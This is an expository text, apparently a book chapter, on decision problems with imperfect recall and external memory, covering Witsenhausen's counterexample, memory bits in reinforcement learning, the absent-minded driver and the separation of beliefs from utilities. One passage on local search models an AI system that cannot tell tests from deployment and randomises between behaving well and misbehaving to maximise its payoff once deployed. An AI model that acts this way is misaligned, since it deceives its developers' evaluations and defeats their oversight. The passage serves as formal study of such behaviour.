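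Witsenhausen's problem is a counterexample to the natural guess that a linear strategy, which multiplies each observation by a fixed number, is optimal whenever the equations are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normal. The guess is correct if each controller knows everything that was known to the earlier controllers whose actions affect its observations, a result that Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, credit to Ho and Chu. Witsenhausen showed that when the second controller lacks that knowledge, a nonlinear strategy can do better than any linear one.

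The standard benchmark has $\sigma=5$ and $k=0.2$:

| Strategy | Cost $J$ |
|---|---|
| First controller does nothing | 0.962 |
| Best linear strategy | 0.960 |
| Witsenhausen's two-level strategy | 0.404 |
| Strategy from Lu and Li's numerical search | 0.174 |

The best linear strategy is hardly better than leaving the first controller idle. It can shrink $x_0$ by about 4%, which takes little control effort but barely helps the second controller, or by about 96%, which leaves the second controller with little to do but takes far more effort. Both options give an objective value of 0.96.

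In Witsenhausen's strategy, the first controller moves $x_0$ to $+5$ if it is positive and to $-5$ if it is negative. The second controller then only has to tell $+5$ from $-5$, which is easy when the noise has standard deviation 1. From its reading $y$ it guesses $5\tanh(5y)$, which is close to $+5$ or $-5$ for almost any reading. The first controller's moves contribute $2(1-\sqrt{2/\pi}) \approx 0.40423$ to the cost, and the second controller's errors add only about 0.00002.

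So $x_1$ works as a lamp with two settings. Unlike the machine's lamp, $x_1$ is also the number to be controlled, so every move changes both the message and the thing being controlled. *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) calls this the "dual role of control".

Adding more levels can lower the cost further. The first controller then has a shorter distance to move, but the levels are closer together, so the second controller confuses them more often. Researchers have searched numerically for the best compromise, and the lowest costs they have found are about 0.167. Lu and Li report that Mitter and Sahai showed that, for suitable choices of $k$ and $\sigma$, strategies with discrete levels can beat the best linear strategy by an arbitrarily large factor.

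Writing is worthwhile only if its penalty is small enough, as with the lamp. Lu and Li claim to have found the exact boundary. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, there is so little to communicate that a linear strategy is best for any $k$. For larger $\sigma$, a linear strategy is best only if $k$ is above a threshold that rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. Their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98 for $\sigma=5$, roughly ten times the benchmark value of $k$. Below the threshold, the best first rule never becomes a straight line, even for extreme values of $x_0$.

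The proof is a preprint from October 2026, and Lu and Li used AI tools to expand their arguments into detailed derivations, so it needs independent checking. Their numerical evidence is consistent with the proof. They searched for strategies that beat the best linear one at 192 combinations of $k$ and $\sigma$, and found one at 39 of them, all below the boundary. At the other 67 points below the boundary, they found no improvement. Lu and Li suggest that the gains there may come only from rare, extreme values of $x_0$, which a search of this kind can miss.

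### Learning with memory bits

The lamp problem is small enough that we can work out the best code by hand. A learning agent has to discover from its rewards alone that it should leave marks and what those marks should mean.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling tested this in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), using bits as the memory. The agent sees the bits as part of its observation and has extra actions that change them, but its policy is otherwise memoryless. They call this approach stigmergy, a term from the study of insects for activity whose results prompt further activity.

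In the main example, a cart travels along a row of five locations to pick up a load at one end and take it to the other. The cart can't sense whether it is loaded, so its position halfway along the row doesn't determine which way it should go. It can solve this problem with one bit, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. The cart drives towards the load while the bit is set and drives back once the bit is cleared.

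There are two ways to provide such a memory. Setting or clearing a bit can be a separate action, which takes up a time step. Or the agent can write to memory while taking an ordinary action, but then each ordinary action needs a version for every possible content of the memory. With ten bits, that multiplies the number of actions by 1,024, so Peshkin and colleagues used separate actions for changing bits.

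They compared two learning algorithms that revise their estimates only at the end of each trial. SARSA(1) adjusts every action in the trial towards the total reward that followed it. VAPS(1) adjusts an action more if the agent took it more often than expected under its policy. Over 50 runs of 1,000 trials, the two did about equally well. Most runs reached the optimal trial length of 9 steps and stayed there, though a few reached it and then got worse.

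The results differed when the experimenters added a second loading point, with a penalty for picking up a load there. VAPS(1) still came close to the best policy in every run, but SARSA(1) did not. An agent that is still exploring sometimes picks up the wrong load by accident, and SARSA(1) then assigns the penalty equally to every action in the trial, including the sensible use of the bit. VAPS(1) assigns more of the penalty to the unusual action.

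These problems needed only one bit. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) reports that the approach did not scale to more complex problems, and argues that bits are the wrong kind of memory because they are too easy to write. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent has to reach a cookie, but a hidden force turns 90% of its upward moves into downward ones until it presses a button. One bit is enough to record whether the agent has pressed the button, but the agent can also set the bit without going near the button, which makes its position seem much better than it is. Neither Q-learning nor a standard actor-critic method consistently solved the task with one bit.

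A smaller task shows how this misleads a learning algorithm. The agent's observations are always the same, and it earns 1 if it takes actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Its memory holds one action of its choice. A good policy saves each action and uses it to choose the next, so when the memory holds 2, action 3 earns the reward. If the agent instead starts with action 2 and saves it, the sequence has already failed, but the memory is the same as it would be after actions 1 and 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, one-step learning values this false start at 0.9 and the correct start at $0.9^2 = 0.81$, because the reward seems one step closer. Q-learning therefore abandons the good policy for one that starts with action 2 and earns nothing, and it keeps switching between the two.

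Toro Icarte and colleagues propose a memory that is harder to misuse. It holds a few past observations, and at each step the agent decides only whether to save the current one. It can keep an observation for longer than a memory that always holds the latest ones, and unlike bits, it can't record an observation that never occurred. A second version also saves the action.

They tested these memories with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, over 30 runs per task, and compared them mainly with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent neural network. In two hallway navigation tasks, the LSTM agents did no better than random, while agents that could save six observations solved both. In two grid worlds designed to test memory, agents that could save three observations found good policies in every run, but about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor ones. Training was also faster with these memories,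 by a factor of 1.06 to 9.85 on ordinary processors. The advantage was smaller in two Atari games, where a single frame shows nearly everything, and the version that also saves actions did poorly there with PPO.

An agent with enough memory may still not learn to use it. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove this for a two-step task in which the best sequence of actions earns 1. Their algorithm starts from random behaviour, uses the exact value of each action under its current policy, and improves the policy in small steps. It still settles on a sequence that earns 0.75, however many bits of memory the agent has.

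They prove that the best memoryless policy matches the best policy based on the full history if the agent can write to the environment in a way that distinguishes histories with different beliefs. They also give an upper bound on the number of bits needed, which depends on the number of observations, actions and possible beliefs. This bound is loose. For the lamp problem it is at least four bits, although one is enough.

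Whether such bits lie inside or outside the agent depends partly on how we describe the system, since a robot's designer could put them on a chip in its body. They differ from the agent state $z$ in earlier sections because the policy chooses what to write to them, whereas a fixed rule updates $z$. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an environment together with such a memory is another POMDP, with the memory as part of the environment state.

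### Traces that happen to be useful

Footprints in snow can guide a walker home even if the walker never meant to leave a trail. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, study traces of this kind. They call an observation $o$ an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if an agent that sees $o$ must have seen $o'$ earlier:

$$\Pr(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1 \quad \text{for some earlier time } t'.$$

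In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page. When she sees a folded page, she can be sure she saw it unfolded before.

Their Theorem 1 is that a history $H$ which contains an artifact has a version $H'$, shorter by one observation, that predicts the next observation equally well:

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H').$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is that the artifact already determines the earlier observation, so deleting that observation loses no information. For instance, if the agent lights the lamp only when the wiring is straight, it can forget that it saw a straight panel once it sees the lit lamp.

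The proof needs slightly more than the definition seems to provide. The artifact must determine when the earlier observation occurred, not only that it occurred, because otherwise deleting the observation could lose information about its timing. The definition also requires certainty, so a lamp that flips one time in ten is not an artifact, even though it raises the value from 0.7 to 0.9. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a more general theory would cover uncertain traces. Whether the lamp is an artifact also depends on the policy, because a lit lamp does not indicate the wiring if the agent lights it for both wirings.

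To measure how much memory the environment can replace, Martin and colleagues compared agents of different capacity with and without a visible path. The agents searched for a goal in a 13 × 13 grid whose cells differed only in faint patterns of noise. They used linear Q-learning, and capacity was the number of adjustable weights per action. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs, with one point for each time the agent reached the goal:

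| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Agent's own fading path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

An agent that had 16 weights and could see the shortest path collected more than three times as much as an agent that had 64 weights and saw no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action.

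I doubt that this is mostly about memory. The agent did not make the shortest path and had not necessarily walked along it, so the path guides the agent more than it records the agent's past. Geometric landmarks, which don't indicate a direction, also helped some agents, perhaps because they make places easier to tell apart. Each weight in these agents belongs to one pixel, so an agent with 16 weights also sees a much smaller part of the image. The effect was far smaller in neural networks that all received the full image. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer collected 4,313 with the path, and one with 32 units per layer collected 4,179 without it.

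The last column is the closest to real external memory, because there the agent itself leaves the trail. The trail seems to help a little at every capacity. The claim that it replaces capacity is based on one result, in which the agent with 256 weights and a trail beat the agent with 400 weights and no path. But that is an easy comparison, since the agent with 400 weights did worse than the one with 256 even when neither had a path. The agent with 256 weights and a trail did not beat the agent with 576 weights and no path.

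These agents received no reward for leaving a trail and would have left one wherever they went. Martin and colleagues call this unintentional memory and compare it with slime mould trails, which some researchers also regard as external memory. They leave open whether an agent can learn to produce such traces on purpose.

An agent is writing to its environment deliberately, rather than leaving a trace that happens to be useful, if it would act differently were it never able to read the result. A walker would leave footprints anyway. The cart in the load-unload problem has no reason to set its bit except to read it later, since setting it uses up a step. The same is true of an agent that gives up reward to light the lamp.

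Traces cause little trouble for an observer judging whether a policy is coherent, because the actions that produce them already make sense for other reasons. Deliberate writing is harder to recognise. On its own, lighting the lamp looks like a waste of fuel or a fondness for light, and it makes sense only together with the agent's rule for responding to the lamp. Good performance also doesn't show that the agent keeps an internal record, and whether competence requires memory at all is a separate question.

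## Finding the best policy when memory is limited

An agent that sees the full state, or remembers everything, can check its policy one decision at a time. The policy is optimal if changing a single decision would not help at any point the agent might reach. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) calls this the "no single improvement" property. This property can fail when the agent state isn't an information state.

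Suppose the agent with the lamp never lights it and always pulls left. This policy has value 0.7. Changing only the lamp rule or only the lever rule gains nothing, because writing to memory and reading from it are useless without each other. Changing both rules can raise the value to 1.

The worst policies are easier to repair. If the two rules follow opposite conventions, the agent earns 0. Reversing either rule alone raises the reward to 1, while reversing both leaves it at 0.

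A search that accepts neutral changes can improve on 0.7. The agent can first adopt the rule of pulling right when the lamp is lit, which changes nothing while the lamp is never lit, and then the rule of lighting the lamp when the wiring is crossed. This no longer works if the lamp flips one time in ten and lighting it uses a little fuel. Pulling right when the lamp is lit then loses 0.04 on average, because the lamp sometimes lights by accident, and lighting the lamp wastes fuel if the agent ignores it. No change to a single rule improves the policy, although a policy that uses the lamp is worth almost 0.9.

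An agent with limited memory is like a team whose members share a goal but can't tell each other what they know. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this interpretation to a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation and its agents follow instructions. Sinha and Mahajan classify the search for the best policy based on an agent state as a decentralised control problem, even though it has only one decision maker. Witsenhausen's two controllers face the same type of problem.

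### Choosing whole rules at once

One way to find the best policy is to take the position of a designer who writes all the agent's rules in advance and then observes nothing. The designer doesn't know which environment state and agent state will occur at time $t$, but can calculate the probability of each combination under the rules chosen so far:

$$\xi_t(s,z) = \Pr(S_t = s,\; Z_t = z).$$

In this approach, which Sinha and Mahajan call the designer's approach, each "action" is an entire decision rule $\pi_t$, which assigns an action to every agent state. The current distribution and the rule fully determine the next distribution, $\xi_{t+1} = F(\xi_t, \pi_t)$. If only the final state has value, the designer can work backwards with

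$$V_T(\xi) = \sum_{s,z} \xi(s,z)\,u(s), \qquad V_t(\xi) = \max_{\pi} V_{t+1}\big(F(\xi,\pi)\big).$$

For the lamp, the agent state at the levers is the lamp's setting. The best lever rule goes by whichever wiring is more probable at each setting, so

$$V(\xi) = \max\{\xi(\text{straight, lit}),\, \xi(\text{crossed, lit})\} + \max\{\xi(\text{straight, dark}),\, \xi(\text{crossed, dark})\}.$$

Each of the four lamp rules produces its own distribution:

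| Lamp rule | Straight, lit | Straight, dark | Crossed, lit | Crossed, dark | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never light | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Always light | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Light if straight | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Light if crossed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The designer can pick either of the last two rules and then the lever rule that matches it. Backward induction on states did not find these policies. Whether it is good to leave the lamp dark on a straight machine depends on what the agent does with the lamp on a crossed machine, and only the whole distribution contains that information.

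The amount of computation grows quickly. With $|A|$ actions and $|Z|$ agent states, there are $|A|^{|Z|}$ deterministic rules for each step. The lamp agent has only four, but an agent with three actions and 20 states has about 3.5 billion. The distributions also form a continuous space with $|S||Z|-1$ dimensions, and the designer needs an exact model of the environment. But nothing random happens from the designer's point of view, so the designer only has to find the best sequence of rules from a single starting distribution.

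### Clocks and coins

The designer may choose a different rule for each step. An agent that has to use the same rule throughout can do much worse, as an example from Sinha and Mahajan shows. The agent starts in the first of an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions is correct. The correct action earns 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. Action 0 is correct in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time, and action 1 is correct everywhere else. The agent's only information is its current observation, which takes one of two values and doesn't identify the cell.

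If the rule can vary with time, the designer can simply list the correct actions in order, because an agent that never errs is in cell $t$ at time $t$. This is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best fixed deterministic policy is worth

$$\frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3},$$

which is about 4.02. The agent endlessly repeats two correct moves and one mistake. Sinha and Mahajan estimate by simulation that randomising makes almost no difference here.

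A time-varying policy relies on a kind of memory, since the agent has to know what time it is. An observer must therefore determine whether the agent has a clock before calling its policy suboptimal. The policy with a value of 4.02 is the best for an agent limited to one deterministic rule, but far from the best for an agent with a clock.

In another of their examples, choosing actions at random helps. There are three states and the agent observes nothing, so a fixed deterministic policy repeats one action for ever. Action 1 gives a reward of −0.5 in every state, while action 0 gives −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best fixed policy chooses action 1 with probability about 0.39.

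If the agent can change its rule over time, it doesn't need the coin. Suppose it tosses one at time 5 in some agent state. With its other rules fixed, its expected total is an average of two numbers, one for each way the coin can land. One of them is at least as high as the average, so the agent can always take the action for that outcome instead. The designer can remove the remaining coins in the same way. Sinha and Mahajan prove this for problems without a last step by showing that the designer's value function is convex, which means that some rule without randomness is always among the best. A fixed rule reuses the same coin at many times, so replacing the coin changes all those decisions at once and the argument fails.

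The best achievable values therefore rank as follows:

$$\text{fixed deterministic} \;\le\; \text{fixed random} \;\le\; \text{time-varying} \;\le\; \text{full history}.$$

In the last two classes, randomising adds nothing. If the agent state is an information state, all four values are equal.

### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. He should leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

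If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he can expect

$$p^2 \times 1 + p(1-p) \times 4 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals $4/3$. He has to randomise separately at each exit, so that he sometimes passes the first and takes the second. Tossing one coin in the bar and sticking to the result would only give him an average of 0 and 1.

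Piccione and Rubinstein call this kind of memory loss absentmindedness. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes it from the lamp agent's forgetfulness by the decision rules each agent uses. A forgetful agent has separate rules for its decisions, as the lamp agent does for writing and reading, whereas an absent-minded agent uses one rule for several decisions because it can't tell whether it has already made one. Isbell proved that without absentmindedness, some deterministic plan is always at least as good as any random one. For example, a driver who could count exits would pass the first exit, take the second, and get 4.

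### Whether the driver should change his mind

Suppose the driver can't randomise, so he plans never to exit. When he reaches an exit, he learns nothing new, because he knew he would reach one. Yet he now thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting would be worth $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 2$, which is more than the 1 he gets from his plan. But if he would exit at any exit he reached, he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

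Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Under the best plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so three fifths of his arrivals are at the first. If he now picks a new probability $p$ for this exit and any later one, he expects

$$\tfrac35\,(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac25\,\big(p + 4(1-p)\big).$$

This is 1.6 for his original $p=2/3$ but 1.8 for $p=1/3$, so he wants to change the plan. The only plan he would never want to change in this way is to continue with probability $4/9$. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, which is less than the original plan's $4/3$.

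Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). Piccione and Rubinstein set out and answer their argument, along with several others, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). According to Aumann and his co-authors, the driver at an exit decides only what to do there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he would continue with probability $2/3$ at the other exit, his options are worth

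$$\text{exit:}\quad \tfrac35 \times 0 + \tfrac25 \times 4 = 1.6$$

$$\text{continue:}\quad \tfrac35\left(\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 4\right) + \tfrac25 \times 1 = 1.6.$$

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal plan always passes this test. But an inferior plan can pass too, because this test also checks one change at a time. The lamp agent that always pulls left passes as well.

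Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver would have to believe that changing his mind at one exit is no evidence about what he does at the other, even though he can't tell the exits apart. They have no firm view on how to resolve the puzzle, but they call commitment to the plan made in the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

Gilboa (1997) argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that a properly formulated decision problem never includes two indistinguishable decisions on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may be called on first. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each exits with probability $1/3$, as in the driver's best plan. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out another equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which the driver can't achieve, so the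 two problems are not equivalent.

Joseph Halpern suggests that a driver who reconsiders his plan should assume he is at the first exit. This makes the original plan optimal again. Piccione and Rubinstein see no reason why a driver should infer his location from wanting to change the plan but not from being content with it.

The replies also differ over what the driver should believe. The figure of $3/5$ comes from counting arrivals at exits. One could instead count trips and split each trip's weight equally among the exits on it, which makes the probability of the first exit $2/3$. In the calculation above, continuing would then be worth $5/3$ and exiting $4/3$, so the driver would no longer be indifferent. Piccione and Rubinstein show that counting trips can also lead to losing bets. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a driver who never exits will pass one exit or two. At every exit, someone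 offers him a bet that wins \$1.10 on the one-exit road and loses \$1 on the other. If he counts trips, he considers the roads equally likely and accepts, but he loses twice on the longer road, so he loses an average of 45 cents a trip.

The case for changing the plan seems weak, because it relies on an odd combination of assumptions, that the driver applies his new probability to this exit and any later one but uses the old probability to work out where he is. If his decision holds at both exits, he faces the same choice as in the bar and should keep $p=2/3$. If it holds only at this exit, he is indifferent between exiting and continuing. For it to hold at this exit and later ones but not earlier ones, he needs some way to carry the decision forward, such as resetting a device that chooses for him. Such a device would be external memory, which Piccione and Rubinstein exclude from the problem.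 The coherence test compares expected final values from the starting belief, so it favors $p=2/3$ in all three cases.

An agent can want to revise its plan without being absent-minded. In the garage problem, an agent following the best memoryless policy stays out of the second garage. Outside it, the agent knows the machine is crossed and would rather enter and pull right, which is worth 1 instead of 0.5. But once inside, it will have forgotten this and will pull left. Pierpaolo Battigalli holds that an agent in this position can't count on its later self to carry out a change of plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is sometimes possible to communicate an order without the reasons for it. For example, an officer in the field may be able to signal the artillery to fire without being able to describe the enemy's position. Such a signal gives the agent a bit of memory, as the lamp does.

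In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a case where the best plan fails the test at the moment of action. The case requires a different model of what the agent knows, in which the situations the agent can't tell apart don't form separate groups. For example, an agent might recognise the first exit when it is there, but think at the second that it could be at either.

### Local search and finite-state controllers

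The driver's problem has one unknown, but larger problems have many, and the expected value is a polynomial in all of them. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, conversely, any problem of maximising a polynomial over sets of probabilities can be written as a decision problem for an agent that forgets. Finding the best plan is therefore NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Finding a plan within a small fixed margin of the best is also NP-hard. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves hardness even for agents that forget but are not absentminded, in trees of depth 3 with at most three actions per decision.

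Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for plans that pass the one-change test, using methods that improve a plan in small steps. Such a method can get stuck, as it could when the agent pulled twice at a blank panel, and one of their examples contains a similar trap. A developer tests an AI system that can't tell a test from real deployment. The developer runs a test with probability $4/5$ and, if the system behaves well, runs a second with the same probability. A system that misbehaves in a test gets 0. Once deployed, it gets 1 for behaving well and 10 for misbehaving. If it behaves well with probability $g$ each time, its expected payoff is

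$$(0.2 + 0.16\,g + 0.64\,g^2)(10 - 9g).$$

The best choice is $g \approx 0.55$, worth about 2.43. Always misbehaving ($g = 0$) is worth 2, and increasing $g$ slightly from 0 lowers the payoff, so a method that starts below about 0.02 and takes small steps will end at 0.

In tests on 61 problems, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished only on the smaller ones. Its limit was about 100,000 nodes in the decision tree for problems like the one above and 20,000 for the others. Local methods handled trees with millions of nodes. The best were regret matching methods, which give more weight to actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. One version matched the best value found by any method on 70.5% of the problems, compared with 44.3% for ordinary gradient steps. In the main results, the local methods also found the best plan whenever the exact solver could confirm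 what it was. This encouraging result covers only small problems, and Tewolde and colleagues construct a case in which both kinds of local method end up arbitrarily far below the best value.

A common choice for problems that continue indefinitely is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of internal nodes. Each node specifies an action or a probability for each action, and the next observation determines the next node. The current node is the agent state $z$.

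Suppose the agent can pull the closed machine's levers again and again, the wiring never changes, and each A earns 1. A controller with two nodes is enough. One node pulls left and the other pulls right, and the agent switches nodes whenever it gets B. With $\gamma=0.9$, the values of the four pairs of wiring and node are:

| | "Left" node | "Right" node |
|---|---|---|
| Straight wiring | 10 | 9 |
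| Crossed wiring | 9 | 10 |

If the agent starts at the "left" node, this policy is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 9 = 9.7$. No policy can do better, because the first pull succeeds with probability at most 0.7 and every later pull is certain to succeed. The best one-node policy is worth 7.

These nodes are not an information state. The agent starts in the "left" node with a belief of 0.7 that the wiring is straight, but whenever it returns to that node or stays there after a pull, its belief is 1. The conditions for an information state are sufficient for an optimal policy, but not necessary. The "left" node also has no single value, since it is worth 9.7 at the start and 10 later. Lambrechts and colleagues note that, for this reason, an equation relating only the values of agent states generally gives wrong answers.

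Evaluating a given controller is easy if the model is known, because it only requires solving a system of linear equations, one for each pair $(s,z)$. Finding the best controller is harder, even when its size is fixed, because it requires choosing both the actions and the rule for moving between nodes.

With the movement rule fixed, Sinha and Mahajan describe how to improve the actions by policy search. The search calculates how a small change in each action probability would affect the expected total, adjusts the probabilities to increase that total, and repeats. At best, this leads to a policy where no small change within the class of fixed random policies has a first-order effect. Such a policy may not be a local maximum. Suppose the lamp agent never lights the lamp and always pulls left. If it starts to light the lamp for crossed wiring with probability $x$, and to pull right at a lit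 lamp with probability $y$, it gains $0.3xy$. This is only 0.00003 if both probabilities are 0.01, and the slope at the starting point is zero.

An agent that has to learn without seeing the environment state doesn't have even this guarantee. Sinha and Mahajan point out that an actor-critic method whose critic uses only the agent state follows the slope of an approximate objective instead of the true one. Q-learning on agent states converges if the agent explores with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action in every agent state. Unlike in an MDP, however, the limit depends on the exploration policy, because that policy affects which hidden states the agent meets at each agent state. The learned policy is also always deterministic, so it can't be the coin-flipping policy that was best in the three-state problem. The bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best history-based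 one is the same as for approximate information states, so it is useful only if the agent state already predicts rewards and its own next value well.

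## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from values

An agent can follow the best policy for its beliefs and values without revealing either. This is true even of the two-lever machine with one pull, a closed panel and no lamp. As before, pulling left is better than pulling right when the product $(2p-1)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)$ is positive, which happens when both factors are positive or both are negative. So an agent that wants A and expects straight wiring pulls left, and so does an agent that wants B and expects crossed wiring. Watching them use a thousand such machines would not distinguish them, since both would pull left every time. An observer also cannot tell from the choice how confident the agent is, since $p=0.51$ and $p=0.99$ lead to the same lever.

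### Reading a belief off a lottery

The observer can learn more by offering the agent other options. A choice between A for certain and B for certain shows which prize the agent wants. Next, the observer offers a ticket that yields A with a known probability $\lambda$ and B otherwise, which the agent can take instead of pulling the left lever. The lever is better than the ticket by

$$(p-\lambda)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big).$$

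An agent that wants A pulls the lever if $\lambda$ is below $p$, its probability of straight wiring, and takes the ticket if $\lambda$ is above $p$. If it switches at 0.7, then $p=0.7$. An agent that wants B and has $p=0.3$ takes the ticket if $\lambda$ is below 0.3 and pulls the lever if $\lambda$ is above 0.3. With a limited number of tickets, the observer can only narrow $p$ to a range.

Tickets can also measure how much an agent values other prizes. If the agent is indifferent between a third prize C and a ticket with $\lambda=0.4$, then C is worth 0.4 on a scale where A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Tickets can show how the agent learns too, because its switching point should move after a mechanic's report.

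### Deriving probabilities and utilities together

The ticket method relies on lotteries with known probabilities. Decision theorists have asked how far an observer can do without these, and which assumptions about the agent's preferences make the method work. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes two lines of work on these questions. In one, which it traces to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, the value of money is taken as given and the agent's betting odds reveal its probabilities. In the other, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the agent's choices between lotteries reveal its utilities.

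Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" also derives utilities. Ramsey starts with an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If the agent is equally happy to get A on heads and B on tails or the other way round, heads has probability 1/2. A prize that is as good as this gamble lies halfway between A and B in value. The observer builds a scale of value by repeatedly finding prizes halfway between those already on it. If the agent is indifferent between the left lever and a prize worth 0.7 on this scale, the probability of straight wiring is 0.7.

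Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), needs no special event. His agent chooses among acts, which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. An event is more probable than another, for this agent, if the agent would rather win the better prize on it. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the three postulates that do most of the work in building this ranking. Applied to the machine, they are:

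- **P2:** If two bets yield the same prize under crossed wiring, the choice between them doesn't depend on what that prize is.
- **P3:** An agent that prefers A to B also prefers A to B under straight wiring and under crossed wiring, unless it treats that wiring as irrelevant to every choice.
- **P4:** If the agent would rather bet on straight wiring than on crossed wiring, it would do so for any pair of prizes of which it prefers one to the other.

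These rank events from less to more probable but don't assign them numerical probabilities. For that, Savage also assumes that one can divide the world into events as improbable as one likes, which requires infinitely many states. Suppose an agent doesn't mind which of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses it bets on. It must then consider them equally probable. If it would rather bet on straight wiring than on any 716 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 717 of them than on straight wiring, its probability of straight wiring is between 0.699 and 0.701.

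Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a shorter derivation in 1963 by allowing bets whose prizes are lottery tickets with known odds. Their approach generalizes the ticket method and works even when there are only two states. The usual conditions on choices between lotteries imply that the value of a bet is a sum with one term for each state. A further condition, state independence, requires the agent to rank tickets the same way in every state. Each term is then a multiple of a single utility function, and the multipliers, scaled to sum to 1, are the probabilities.

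The theorems of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann show that the probabilities are unique, and the utilities unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, only among explanations of an agent's choices in which a prize is worth the same in every state. They are usually read without this restriction, but the choices can satisfy every postulate even if the agent values a prize more in some states than in others.

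### When the worth of a prize depends on the wiring

Suppose prize A needs refills, which are easier to get from a straight machine. Write $d_s$ for how much more A is worth than B if the machine is straight, and $d_c$ for the same difference if it is crossed. As long as nothing the agent does affects the wiring, the value of any policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{constant} + p\,d_s \Pr(A \mid \text{straight}, \pi) + (1-p)\,d_c \Pr(A \mid \text{crossed}, \pi).$$

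The constant is the value of getting B for certain, which is the same for every policy. The agent's belief and values affect its choices only through the two products $p\,d_s$ and $(1-p)\,d_c$. Compare a confident agent, with $p=0.7$ and differences of 1 and 1, with an undecided agent, with $p=0.5$ and differences of 1.4 and 0.6:

$$0.7 \times 1 = 0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7, \qquad 0.3 \times 1 = 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3.$$

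The two agents make the same choices in every problem of this kind. Offering tickets doesn't distinguish them, because a ticket yields A with probability $\lambda$ under both wirings, and both agents switch at $\lambda=0.7$. An observer who uses the ticket method therefore infers a probability of 0.7 for both agents, which is right for the confident agent but wrong for the undecided agent, whose true probability is 0.5.

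More observations don't separate beliefs from values either. If the mechanic with 80% accuracy reports that the wiring is crossed, each agent multiplies its first product by 0.2 and its second by 0.8. Both get 0.14 and 0.24, so both pull right. Their beliefs still differ after the report, but the difference in their values still offsets this exactly.

Nothing is special about 0.5. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general construction. Take an agent with probabilities $p(s)$ and utility $u$, and choose any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are positive in every state. If we define

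$$u_s(x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x),$$

then $q$ and $u_s$ give every bet the same expected value as $p$ and $u$. The new explanation fits the same choices, so those choices satisfy Savage's P3 and P4 just as well as before. All that the choices establish about the agent's belief is that it gives some probability to each wiring.

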